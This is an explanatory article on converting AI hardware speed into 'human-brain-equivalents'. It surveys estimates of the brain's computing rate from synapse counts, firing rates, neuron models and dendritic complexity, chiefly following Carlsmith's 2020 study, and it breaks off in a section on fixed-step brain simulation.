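# Measuring personal AI in human-brain-equivalents and exaFLOPS: how the comparisons are made and what they show

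## What a human-brain-equivalent of computing means

A human-brain-equivalent is an amount of computing hardware whose arithmetic speed matches the speed that a writer has assumed for one human brain. The unit turns up in forecasts and scenarios about artificial intelligence, usually to make a large hardware number easier to picture. A typical claim runs like this: by some year a person will have a personal AI of 1 exaFLOPS, which equals N human brains, while the largest AI clusters will equal some far larger number. The hardware may be a machine that the person owns, or a share of a distant data centre that works for that person. Either way the conversion is one line of arithmetic:

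N = (peak rate × utilisation) / B

The peak rate is the number of operations per second the hardware could perform if its arithmetic units were never idle. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload reaches. B, the assumed brain rate, is the number of operations per second that the writer treats as equivalent to one brain.

If we assume 100 per cent utilisation for simplicity, a machine of 1 exaFLOPS (10^18 operations per second) equals 1,000 brains if B is 10^15 operations per second, and one brain if B is 10^18. If B is 10^22, which is close to the ceiling that some arguments from the brain's energy supply give, the same machine equals 0.0001 of a brain.

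Almost all the uncertainty comes from B. Manufacturers publish peak rates, and even poor utilisation rarely changes the answer as much as a different value of B does. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculated how much machine computing a civilisation's energy supply could support and converted the result to brains by the same division. He set B at 10^16 and warned that the brain counts could be wrong by at least a factor of ten in either direction. Ratios between machines avoid this problem. A cluster with a million times the speed of a personal device has a million times as many brain-equivalents, whatever the value of B, because B cancels when one figure is divided by the other.

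### Operations, rates and totals

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Suleyman pictures a room full of people with calculators, in which each press of the equals button is one FLOP. If all eight billion people alive pressed the button once a second, they would need about four years to do what a 1 exaFLOPS machine can do in one second.

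FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. The usual prefixes apply: a teraFLOPS is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaFLOPS 10^15, an exaFLOPS 10^18 and a zettaFLOPS 10^21. For a sense of scale, the V100, an AI chip that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, so 1 exaFLOPS took ten thousand of them. Sharma gives about 50 petaFLOPS for each of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, which enter volume production in 2026, and twenty of those reach the same total. (The comparison flatters the newer chip, since its rating counts operations on much shorter numbers.)

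A total amount of computation, by contrast, is measured in FLOP, without the "per second". FLOPS relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. A 1 exaFLOPS machine running at full speed for a day would perform about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Totals matter because AI systems use hardware in two different ways. Training creates a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds; inference is the running of the finished model. Training requires running the model over and over, so it takes far more computation than running the finished model once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of ResNet-152, which sorts photographs into categories. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a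 Go-playing system from DeepMind, played about five million games against itself in training.

B is the rate of computing needed to run something, so a brain-equivalent is most naturally a measure of inference. That suits claims about personal AI, where a person's hardware typically runs a model that a company has trained elsewhere. But one can infer little from a thousand brain-equivalents on a desk about whether anyone can afford to train a model worth running there. Nor can one work out the computing needed for training just from the computing needed for running. A forum post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute comes out about ten million times lower when one estimates it from brains.

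Besides fast arithmetic, a computer needs enough memory to store the information a task requires and enough communication speed to keep its arithmetic units supplied with it. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a brain simulation without enough memory to hold all of its connection strengths, about 10,000 terabytes, and so had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and communication, and he warns against using the estimates to decide which actual computers could do a person's work.

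### The brain in a few numbers

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 junctions called synapses. A neuron typically receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own along a single long fibre, the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next cell, making that cell more or less likely to fire. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event.

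Some synapses affect the next cell strongly and others hardly at all. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of the effect in one number, the synaptic weight. The parameters of an artificial neural network are a loose counterpart, since many of them multiply an incoming signal before the network adds the results together. This resemblance explains why so many writers who estimate B start from synapses and allow one or a few operations for each event, though it doesn't show that a synapse performs multiplication.

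Synaptic weights change with experience, over widely varying periods, and these changes appear to store much of what the brain learns. A typical finished AI model keeps its parameters fixed while it runs. So a value of B meant to cover everything a brain does must allow for learning during operation, which typical AI inference does not include. The brain also has signals outside this basic picture, such as chemicals that spread through whole groups of cells.

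The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb draws. This figure matters for B because physical laws set a minimum energy for some kinds of computation.

### Enough, the minimum and the equivalent

A FLOP/s figure for the brain has to describe what a computer would need, because neurons do not add or multiply numbers in scientific notation. Carlsmith chose to ask how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. He defines a task as a required relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading the description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour or, within a week, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* as well as an average reviewer would. The definition does not cover whether the computer would be conscious or matter morally.

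He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He called his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and said explicitly that none of them was the brain's "equivalent".

He explains the difference with a bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and need to know whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know is an old one nearby. If it is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not the smallest number that would be, because a cleverer design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, you can still try to work out how many bricks would be enough to do the same job as the steel. But you can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to until you say what you want the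 number for.

The brain is the steel bridge. A computation budget based on it can show that a certain number of FLOP/s suffices, and hence that the minimum is no higher, while leaving open how much lower the minimum lies. (Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the brain to perform at least some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, using most of its resources. If he is right, the two numbers are not far apart for those tasks.)

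If B is merely enough computing to do the work of one human brain, dividing 1 exaFLOPS by B gives an N of 1,000 brains, which is a lower bound on what the hardware could do, since better software might get the work of more people out of it. If B is the true minimum, N is an upper bound that only the best possible software would reach. In both cases N measures the hardware's potential, so it stays the same even if the device has poor software or none.

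Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" into four groups and finds problems with each. The simplest is the FLOP/s needed to match the brain's task performance by any method. This is close to his own question, but strictly it means the minimum FLOP/s, which we cannot find by studying one example of a working brain.

A stricter reading requires the computer to do the tasks in a brain-like way, but it is hard to say how brain-like. A program might reproduce the spikes of each neuron, the chemistry inside each neuron, or only the average activity of large groups of cells, and the computing required differs enormously. If only the outputs have to match, the stricter reading reduces to task performance alone. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2008 roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for running a copy of a brain on a computer, and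 attributes the width of the range to uncertainty about the level of detail required. On those figures, 1 exaFLOPS is anything from a thousand brains to a trillionth of one. Estimates can differ even for a single model. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) rates the human brain, as modeled by one brain-inspired hardware design, at 86 petaFLOPS to 1.72 exaFLOPS by one method and 6.24 exaFLOPS by another, although the paper presents the methods as equivalent.

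A findability restriction defines B as the FLOP/s used by a system that some realistic training process or engineering effort could produce. This is probably the most useful definition for someone who wants to know what a personal AI will do, because a device can only run software that exists. But B then depends on how good people are at making AI systems, so it is no longer a fact about brains. A better training method would lower B, and the same device would then count as more brain-equivalents with no change to its hardware.

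The remaining group treats the brain like an engineered computer with a specification sheet. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) includes a table that lists the human brain at 1,000,000 and Nvidia's A100 chip at 312 in the same column. The A100 is rated at 312 teraFLOPS, so the brain's entry appears to mean 1 exaFLOPS. Engineers can rate a chip this way because they built its circuits to perform FLOPs, which anyone can count, but for a brain one must first decide what to count. Carlsmith suggests that the analogy either reduces to task performance or brain-likeness, or raises questions of its own. Even for ordinary computers, which engineers fully understand, estimating FLOP/s by counting activity in low-level parts such as transistors gives figures that are substantially too high.

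These distinctions tend to get lost when one paper reuses another's estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes from Carlsmith the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, as what the brain "does the equivalent of". It then raises the figure by one to two orders of magnitude, to 10^24 FLOP a year, because it considers the brain highly efficient. But Carlsmith's figure was already an estimate of what a computer with suitable software would need. The increase makes sense as a judgement about findability, if one expects the software that people manage to build to be less efficient than that, but it makes less sense as a correction for the brain's efficiency. The model allows for a further two orders of magnitude of error in either direction, which is enough to cover the confusion, although the margin was not included for that purpose.

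### Where the unit came from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, did much to popularize the comparison. Both forecast when affordable computers would reach the power of a human brain. Moravec argued that computer power set the pace of AI, but neither man thought hardware was all that mattered. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software.

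A post on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, turns estimates of the brain's computing power into named units. It reprints a passage from the writer's 2007 book *Beyond AI*, which rates brains and machines by the exponent of ten in their operations per second. The early computer ENIAC rates 3.7, a good desktop PC of 2007 about 11, and a person with pencil and paper about minus two. A rating of 16 is one "Kurzweil Human Equivalent Processing Power", or Kurzweil HEPP. A Moravec HEPP is 13.5, and a Minsky HEPP, named after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is 11. A machine of 1 exaFLOPS would rate 18, if each operation counts as a FLOP. Because the scale is logarithmic, the two-point difference between 18 and 16 means that the machine equals 10^2, or 100, Kurzweil HEPP.

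The largest of these units is 100,000 times the smallest, and the post's explanation shows that the gap reflects different assumptions about what AI requires as well as disagreement over measurement. On this account, Kurzweil's figure is based on the idea that AI will have to copy the brain's circuits at a fairly low level, and Moravec's on the idea that engineers can find more efficient ways to do many of the things the brain does inefficiently. Minsky's rating reflects his view that existing computers were already fast enough for AI, so the writer used the speed of a good PC rather than an estimate of the brain's computing power. The HEPPs therefore measure different things, although Carlsmith, who found it unclear what Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, saw some support for reading both as concerned only with task performance.

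Here is what 1 exaFLOPS amounts to, at full utilisation, under the single values and narrower ranges mentioned so far:

| Source of B | B (FLOP/s) | Brains in 1 exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky HEPP (Foresight Institute) | 10^11 | 10 million |
| Moravec HEPP (Foresight Institute) | 10^13.5 | about 32,000 |
| Carlsmith, "enough" | 10^15 | 1,000 |
| Kurzweil HEPP (Foresight Institute) | 10^16 | 100 |
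| Sharma, central value | 10^16 | 100 |
| *GATE*, after its increase | about 3 × 10^16 | about 30 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.24 × 10^18 | about 12 to 0.16 |
| *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 10^18 | 1 |

Even writers who define the unit carefully find it hard to keep to the definition. Sharma calls the brain-equivalent a rough yardstick and says he is making no claim about minds. Later in the same paper, he imagines a civilisation that controls a planet's worth of energy and uses 1 per cent of it for computing, and he describes the resulting 10^10 brain-equivalents as "roughly one digital mind per inhabitant".

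Estimating the number of minds, or of any other kind of individual, requires separate assumptions. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tries to forecast how many AI systems with person-like traits will exist in the coming decades. He notes that counting basic operations avoids having to tell one AI individual from another, but still requires knowing what the totals mean and how heavily people use the hardware. He also points out that one model on one cluster of chips might supply the conversation for a hundred different virtual friends. Each friend's user would meet one companion, but the cluster's figure in brain-equivalents would be the same as if it served a single person.

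## Estimates from counting signals between neurons

Most estimates of B start from the synapses. Multiply the number of synapses in the brain by the average number of spikes that reach each one in a second, and the result is the number of synaptic events per second. The remaining step is to assume how many FLOP it takes to reproduce what matters about a single event:

B = synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event

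Anatomists know the number of synapses to within about a factor of ten. The average firing rate is harder to measure, and the number of operations per signal depends on a judgement about which details of a synapse matter to the brain's abilities. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, lists published estimates of the brain's computing rate from all methods, ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Simple estimates based on counting synapses run from 10^12 to about 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly the bottom third of that range on a logarithmic scale.

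### Five versions of the same multiplication

Carlsmith collected nine simple estimates of this kind and several more elaborate ones. The table lists five of them, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil (in a 1999 book) and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who offered his figure as a lower bound.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Counted for each signal | Result per second | What drives the result |
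|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 | largest synapse count |
| Freitas 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 bit, or 1/64 of a FLOP | about 10^12 | few synapses, and the division by 64 |
| Bostrom 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits, each an operation | about 10^17 | high firing rate |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 | highest firing rate |
| Sarpeshkar 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | about 50 FLOP | 6 × 10^16 | work for each signal |

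Some of the disagreement comes from how the estimates convert signals into computer operations, rather than from differences about the brain. Freitas counted 10^14 bits per second and divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers of the time worked on 64-bit numbers. But a computer uses a whole operation to add one synapse's contribution to a running total, however few bits it contains, unless a programmer packs many contributions into one number. Bostrom assumed five bits per signal and counted every bit as an operation. These two conventions alone make the estimates differ by a factor of 320.

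Kurzweil's 200 signals per second is closer to a maximum than an average, like a chip's peak rate. In his 2005 book, he derived a similar total from a reset time of five milliseconds, the pause a neuron needs before it can act again. Most neurons are idle most of the time.

If all five rows use one signal per second and one FLOP per signal, the results run from 10^13 to 10^15, and the synapse count explains all of the remaining difference. The estimates look independent, but they share a method, and Carlsmith points out that if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. (Nor does the arithmetic always hold up. The engineer Carver Mead wrote in 1990 of 10^16 synapses that each receive about ten pulses a second, and gave the total as 10^16 operations, where the multiplication gives 10^17.)

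### Synapses and firing rates

Carlsmith's own calculation rests on the argument that processes inside a neuron can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model of the brain that reproduces those signals can therefore skip or summarise the rest. He divides the model's work into the transmission of signals at synapses, the process that determines whether a neuron spikes, learning, and any other kinds of signal.

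He uses 10^14 to 10^15 for the number of synapses, and more recent work on human neurons gives no reason to change that range. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), gives about 16 billion neurons for the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It includes calculations for cells with 10,000 and with 30,000 synaptic inputs. Even if every neuron in the cortex had 30,000, the cortex would contain about 5 × 10^14 synapses.

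The firing rate made the bigger difference in the older estimates. Some human neurons can fire more than 300 times a second under stimulation, but rates recorded in living brains are usually between 0.01 and 10 hertz (spikes per second). The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10 hertz.

The brain's energy supply suggests a lower average firing rate. Each spike lets ions cross the cell membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support and arrived at an average of 0.16 hertz. When he chose values that all understated the energy a spike uses, he still got only 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 hertz would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 hertz more than the whole body does. On those figures, Bostrom's 100 hertz and Kurzweil's 200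 are impossible as averages, and Merkle's 10 is doubtful.

Direct recordings may also overstate the average firing rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. In the part of a cat's cortex that first receives visual signals, more than 90 per cent of neurons may fire too rarely to show up in recordings, according to one estimate.

Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 hertz and gave the energy calculations the most weight. One weakness is that Lennie's figure describes the cortex, while about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping control movement. But the calculation needs the rate at a typical synapse, and most cerebellar neurons have comparatively few synapses each, so they affect the result less than their number suggests. If the true average were 10 hertz, the top of the range would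 rise tenfold, but Lennie's estimate would have to be too low by one or two orders of magnitude.

Multiplying these figures gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The top of that range may not be physically possible, because each spike probably uses more energy when a neuron has more synapses. Carlsmith notes that 10,000 synapses per neuron might be incompatible with the higher firing rates.

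### What one signal costs

The lowest plausible estimate is one FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse. A computer can represent the spike by adding the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving cell, without multiplying, because a spike either arrives or does not. Artificial neural networks do multiply, because their units pass on graded numbers, which people often compare to firing rates. That takes two FLOPs per connection, but a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so each spike should count as fewer than two.

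These operations can be quite imprecise. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Other estimates go as low as two strengths, or a single bit. For the voltage of a neuron, Christof Koch suggested 6 to 7 bits in his 1999 textbook. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, rather than the 32 bits of a standard FLOP. A fair comparison with his figures therefore uses a machine's speed on 8-bit numbers.

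Signaling at a real synapse is more complicated than an addition, partly because it involves chance. A spike only sometimes triggers the release of neurotransmitter, with a probability that varies between synapses from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Christiano expected that a program could imitate this with random numbers and little computation. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, thought it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

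A synapse's effect also builds and fades gradually, because ion channels in the receiving cell open and close over several milliseconds and the voltage changes with them. Sarpeshkar treats the shape of this response as central to what synapses compute and allows 40 FLOP for it. Adding at least one FLOP for multiplication and ten for learning gives the figure of about 50 in the table. Two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed thought a model could summarise the response fairly easily or leave it out.

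Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP per event covers one engineer's estimate, Sarpeshkar's 40, and leaves a margin for anything Carlsmith might have missed. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, synaptic transmission takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. This range counts no computation at a synapse when no spike is arriving, whereas simulations that update every synapse at fixed time steps start from much higher totals.

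### When a neuron spikes

A model must also work out when each neuron spikes. Synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of a thousand or more, but neurons need updating more often, which roughly offsets the difference. A synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or once in ten seconds, whereas a neuron model usually recalculates the state of the cell a thousand times a second or more.

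The computation required depends on the neuron model. Artificial neural networks often use a function called a ReLU, which outputs the sum of a unit's inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Applying this function takes about one FLOP. If the model recalculates every 10 milliseconds, simulating each neuron takes about 100 FLOP/s, and simulating 10^11 neurons takes about 10^13 FLOP/s.

Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 model uses two equations to track a neuron's voltage and its recovery after a spike. It takes 13 FLOP per neuron for each millisecond of simulated time, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The integrate-and-fire model needs equally little computation. It adds up inputs until they reach a threshold, records a spike and starts again. According to Izhikevich, his model can reproduce some familiar behaviour that simple integrate-and-fire models cannot, such as the way many neurons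 fire more and more slowly under a steady input.

The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model represents the physics of a neuron more closely. Its differential equations describe how channels for different ions open and close as the voltage changes, and how the resulting currents change the voltage. In its basic form, it treats the neuron as a single compartment with one voltage. It needs 120 FLOP per neuron for every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

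Carlsmith regards Izhikevich's model as a decent default and thinks Hodgkin-Huxley is probably more than the brain's tasks require, so his range for this part is also 10^13 to 10^17. One reason to think a simpler model may be enough is that simple models predict real spikes fairly well. Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud reported in 2009 that an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, and 81.6 per cent of those of an interneuron, a cell that connects neurons locally. No model could predict every spike, because a real neuron doesn't respond identically to the same input twice.

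That evidence is limited because the cells were in a dish and the experimenters injected current at random. In a living brain, the input arrives through thousands of synapses spread over the dendrites. It is also hard to know whether the spikes a model misses matter. Carlsmith compares the possible failure to predicting the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

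The top of the range could equally be too high. Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOP, the amount needed to simulate one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, only when a neuron spikes. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the whole brain would then need about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times less than the top of the range. Christiano likewise suggested that a program could collect inputs over a period and then calculate all the spikes for that period together.

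### Learning and other signals

Up to this point the calculation describes a brain that never changes, so the cost of learning has to be added.

The slowest changes take little compute to reproduce because they are rare. In two weeks, adult mice replace only 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses form. Synaptic weights change more often. Under a Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the cells on either side, one update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual method for training AI systems, sends error signals backwards through the network. This backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so learning roughly doubles the total. Several of the researchers Carlsmith consulted favoured compute budgets of about that size.

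Lennie's energy figures, read naively, also fit a factor of two. More than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If the computation needed rises in proportion to energy use, learning would less than double it. That assumption is very doubtful, because a process that uses very little energy can still take many FLOP to simulate.

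A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not wipe out old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that it needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one parameter per synapse. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses, and this would require more computation. Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, and he counts this among the largest uncertainties in the method.

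Carlsmith adds nothing for other kinds of signal. A nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, molecules that drift through the space between cells and act on whole groups of neurons. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons but use perhaps 3 per cent as much energy each. The case for leaving out electrical synapses is weaker. These are direct openings between cells that pass current in a fraction of a millisecond, so a simulation might have to update them a thousand times a second. They could then account for most of the computation unless they were a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat their role as minor.

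### The total and the probabilities

The estimates for transmission, firing and learning each reach at most 10^17 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives the total as 10^13 to 10^17. Adding the three would give about three times as much at each end, but he considered that much precision misleading.

He began with one FLOP per synaptic event, saw that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover various complications, and admits that his low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent. The matching ranges therefore shouldn't be counted as three separate confirmations.

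Overall, he concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. That figure is in the middle of the range from synapse counting. He gave a less than 10 per cent chance that 10^21 FLOP/s, which is four orders of magnitude above the top of the range, is too little. He based this partly on separate arguments about the brain's energy supply.

Across the range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS per brain, a 1 exaFLOPS machine at full utilisation would equal between 100,000 brains and 10. At 10^21 FLOPS per brain, it would equal a thousandth of a brain.

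Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus among neuroscientists. He warns that how he found his interviewees may have favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

### The objection from dendrites

The most serious challenge to these numbers is that dendrites, which a simple model treats as wires carrying signals to the cell body, can amplify some combinations of inputs and produce local spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living brains, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to cover such effects, which brought his upper estimate for simulating a personality to 10^19 calculations per second.

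In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed biophysical model of a large pyramidal neuron. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. A good match required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. This network explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage and scored 0.99 on predicting spikes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

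They then removed the NMDA receptors from the biophysical model. These receptors pass current freely only when neurotransmitter arrives while the local voltage is already raised, so inputs that arrive close together reinforce one another. Without the receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so they were the reason more layers had been needed.

Carlsmith calculated how much computation the deep network needs. For every simulated millisecond, its first layer performs about 5.7 million multiplications and the other six layers together perform about 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so simulating one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain with 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, twenty thousand times the top of his range.

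That last multiplication gives too high a total, because the network imitates a large cortical cell, while most of the brain's neurons are cerebellar cells with far fewer inputs. Applying the figure only to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex lowers the total to about 3 × 10^20, which is below the 10^21 that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary.

The estimate of computation per neuron may also be too high. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper limit and say that a much smaller one might work as well. They also required very exact predictions, and the brain may not depend on the timing of every spike. Simpler models have been enough for less demanding tests. In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of a model pyramidal neuron with over 90 per cent accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the sum.

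A deeper problem is that the difficulty of predicting something is a poor measure of what it can compute. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a living neuron of this type could be taught a task the deep network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that the test could succeed.

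Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much they add to the compute needed to model a neuron. Much of what dendrites do is sum a group of inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the result, and a branching tree cannot have more such groups than it has inputs. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear function takes 10, modeling a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendrites takes 1,010 FLOP per time step. Adding ten dendritic subunits, each handling 100 inputs, raises this to 1,120. Even a subunit for every input would require no more than about 11 times as many FLOP as the model without dendrites.

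Carlsmith recognises that the argument is weaker when applied to synapse counting. It assumes that the simple model already includes operations for every input at every time step, but his own estimate includes them only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 synapses and an average rate of 1 hertz, about one spike arrives per millisecond. Recalculating 100 subunits every millisecond could then make the neuron require hundreds of times more computation.

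The number of subunits therefore matters. Shapira and colleagues report that a model of a human pyramidal neuron from the upper layers of the cortex can produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. If each of these 25 regions takes 11 FLOP per millisecond, as in Amodei's example, and the cell body takes another 10, the total is about 285,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The NMDA response may well take more than 11 FLOP to reproduce, but this rough estimate for neurons with active dendrites falls within Carlsmith's range, towards the top.

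Other results in the review suggest greater complexity. Deep networks trained to imitate models of human and rat neurons matched the human models less well at a given depth. Beniaguev co-wrote that study, so it extends the 2020 result but doesn't independently confirm it. A worse match at the same depth also doesn't translate directly into FLOP/s. Some human dendrites respond when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. A single artificial unit that only weights and adds its inputs can't do this, although a few units together can.

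Human neurons' spikes can also track faster changes in input, up to about 400 to 600 hertz, compared with 100 to 200 in rats. We can infer little from this about how often the neurons fire on average. But if the human brain uses such rapid changes, the neuron model that requires the least computation is too coarse, because it recalculates only once every 10 milliseconds. Ruling it out would remove some of the support for a figure as low as 10^13.

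### Reasons the count could be too high

Counting every synapse and spike may also include a lot of activity that a computer wouldn't need to reproduce. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. Recordings suggest that the joint activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. If a model could track those ten or so quantities instead of each cell, B might be much smaller than 10^13. Carlsmith put this at the top of his list for further study.

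Carlsmith also tried the method on a chip of known speed, the V100, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate its speed at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. Synapses are not transistors, and a count made at the wrong level of detail could also be too low if it left out something essential. On balance, he found the arguments for smaller FLOP/s budgets more convincing than those for larger ones.

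### Where the orders of magnitude come from

The table below shows how much each input contributes to the disagreement. The wider ranges come from the estimates already described.

| Input | Carlsmith's range | Orders of magnitude | Wider range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1 | 10^13 (Freitas) to 10^15 (Merkle) | 2 |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 to 1 hertz | 1 | 0.1 to 200 hertz (Kurzweil 1999) | about 3 |
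| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 to 100 | 2 | 1/64 (Freitas) to 1,000 (Kurzweil 2005) | about 5 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for spiking | 10^2 to 10^6 | 4 | 10^2 to 2 × 10^10 (Beniaguev) | about 8 |
| Learning | under 1 to 100 FLOP per event | 2 or more | no agreed upper limit | unknown |

Carlsmith's calculation multiplies the synapse count, the firing rate and the FLOP per event, so their ranges combine to span four orders of magnitude. The neuron model is added as a separate term. It also spans four orders of magnitude, two from the complexity of the equations (1 to about 100 FLOP per step) and two from the length of the step (10 milliseconds to a tenth of a millisecond). This term hardly affects the total until it exceeds the synaptic term, after which it accounts for almost all of the total.

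Better anatomy can therefore narrow the estimate of B only slightly. An exact count of the brain's synapses would remove about one order of magnitude of uncertainty, but the choice of neuron model would still leave about six. Simulating a cortical neuron takes about 10^4 FLOP/s if Izhikevich's model is accurate enough, or about 10^10 if nothing simpler than the deep network is.

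## Estimates from simulating the brain in detail

Estimates from counting signals assume that a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations do far more work because they divide time into short, fixed steps and recalculate the state of everything in the model at every step, whether or not anything has happened. If a simulation updates each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses 1,000 times a second, it performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update takes at least one FLOP. The bottom of this range is the top of Carlsmith's range from synapse counting, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, which are common, the simulation performs 10^18 to 10^19 updates per second.

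### Fixed steps and events

A synapse can keep changing when no spikes arrive. The effect of the last spike takes several milliseconds to fade, and a synapse that has just released neurotransmitter may have less available for the next spike until it recovers. A fixed-step simulation recalculates these changes at every time step. An event-driven simulation calculates them all at once when the next spike arrives. At an average firing rate of 1 hertz, it updates each synapse about once a second, instead of the 1,000 or 10,000 times a fixed-step simulation would.

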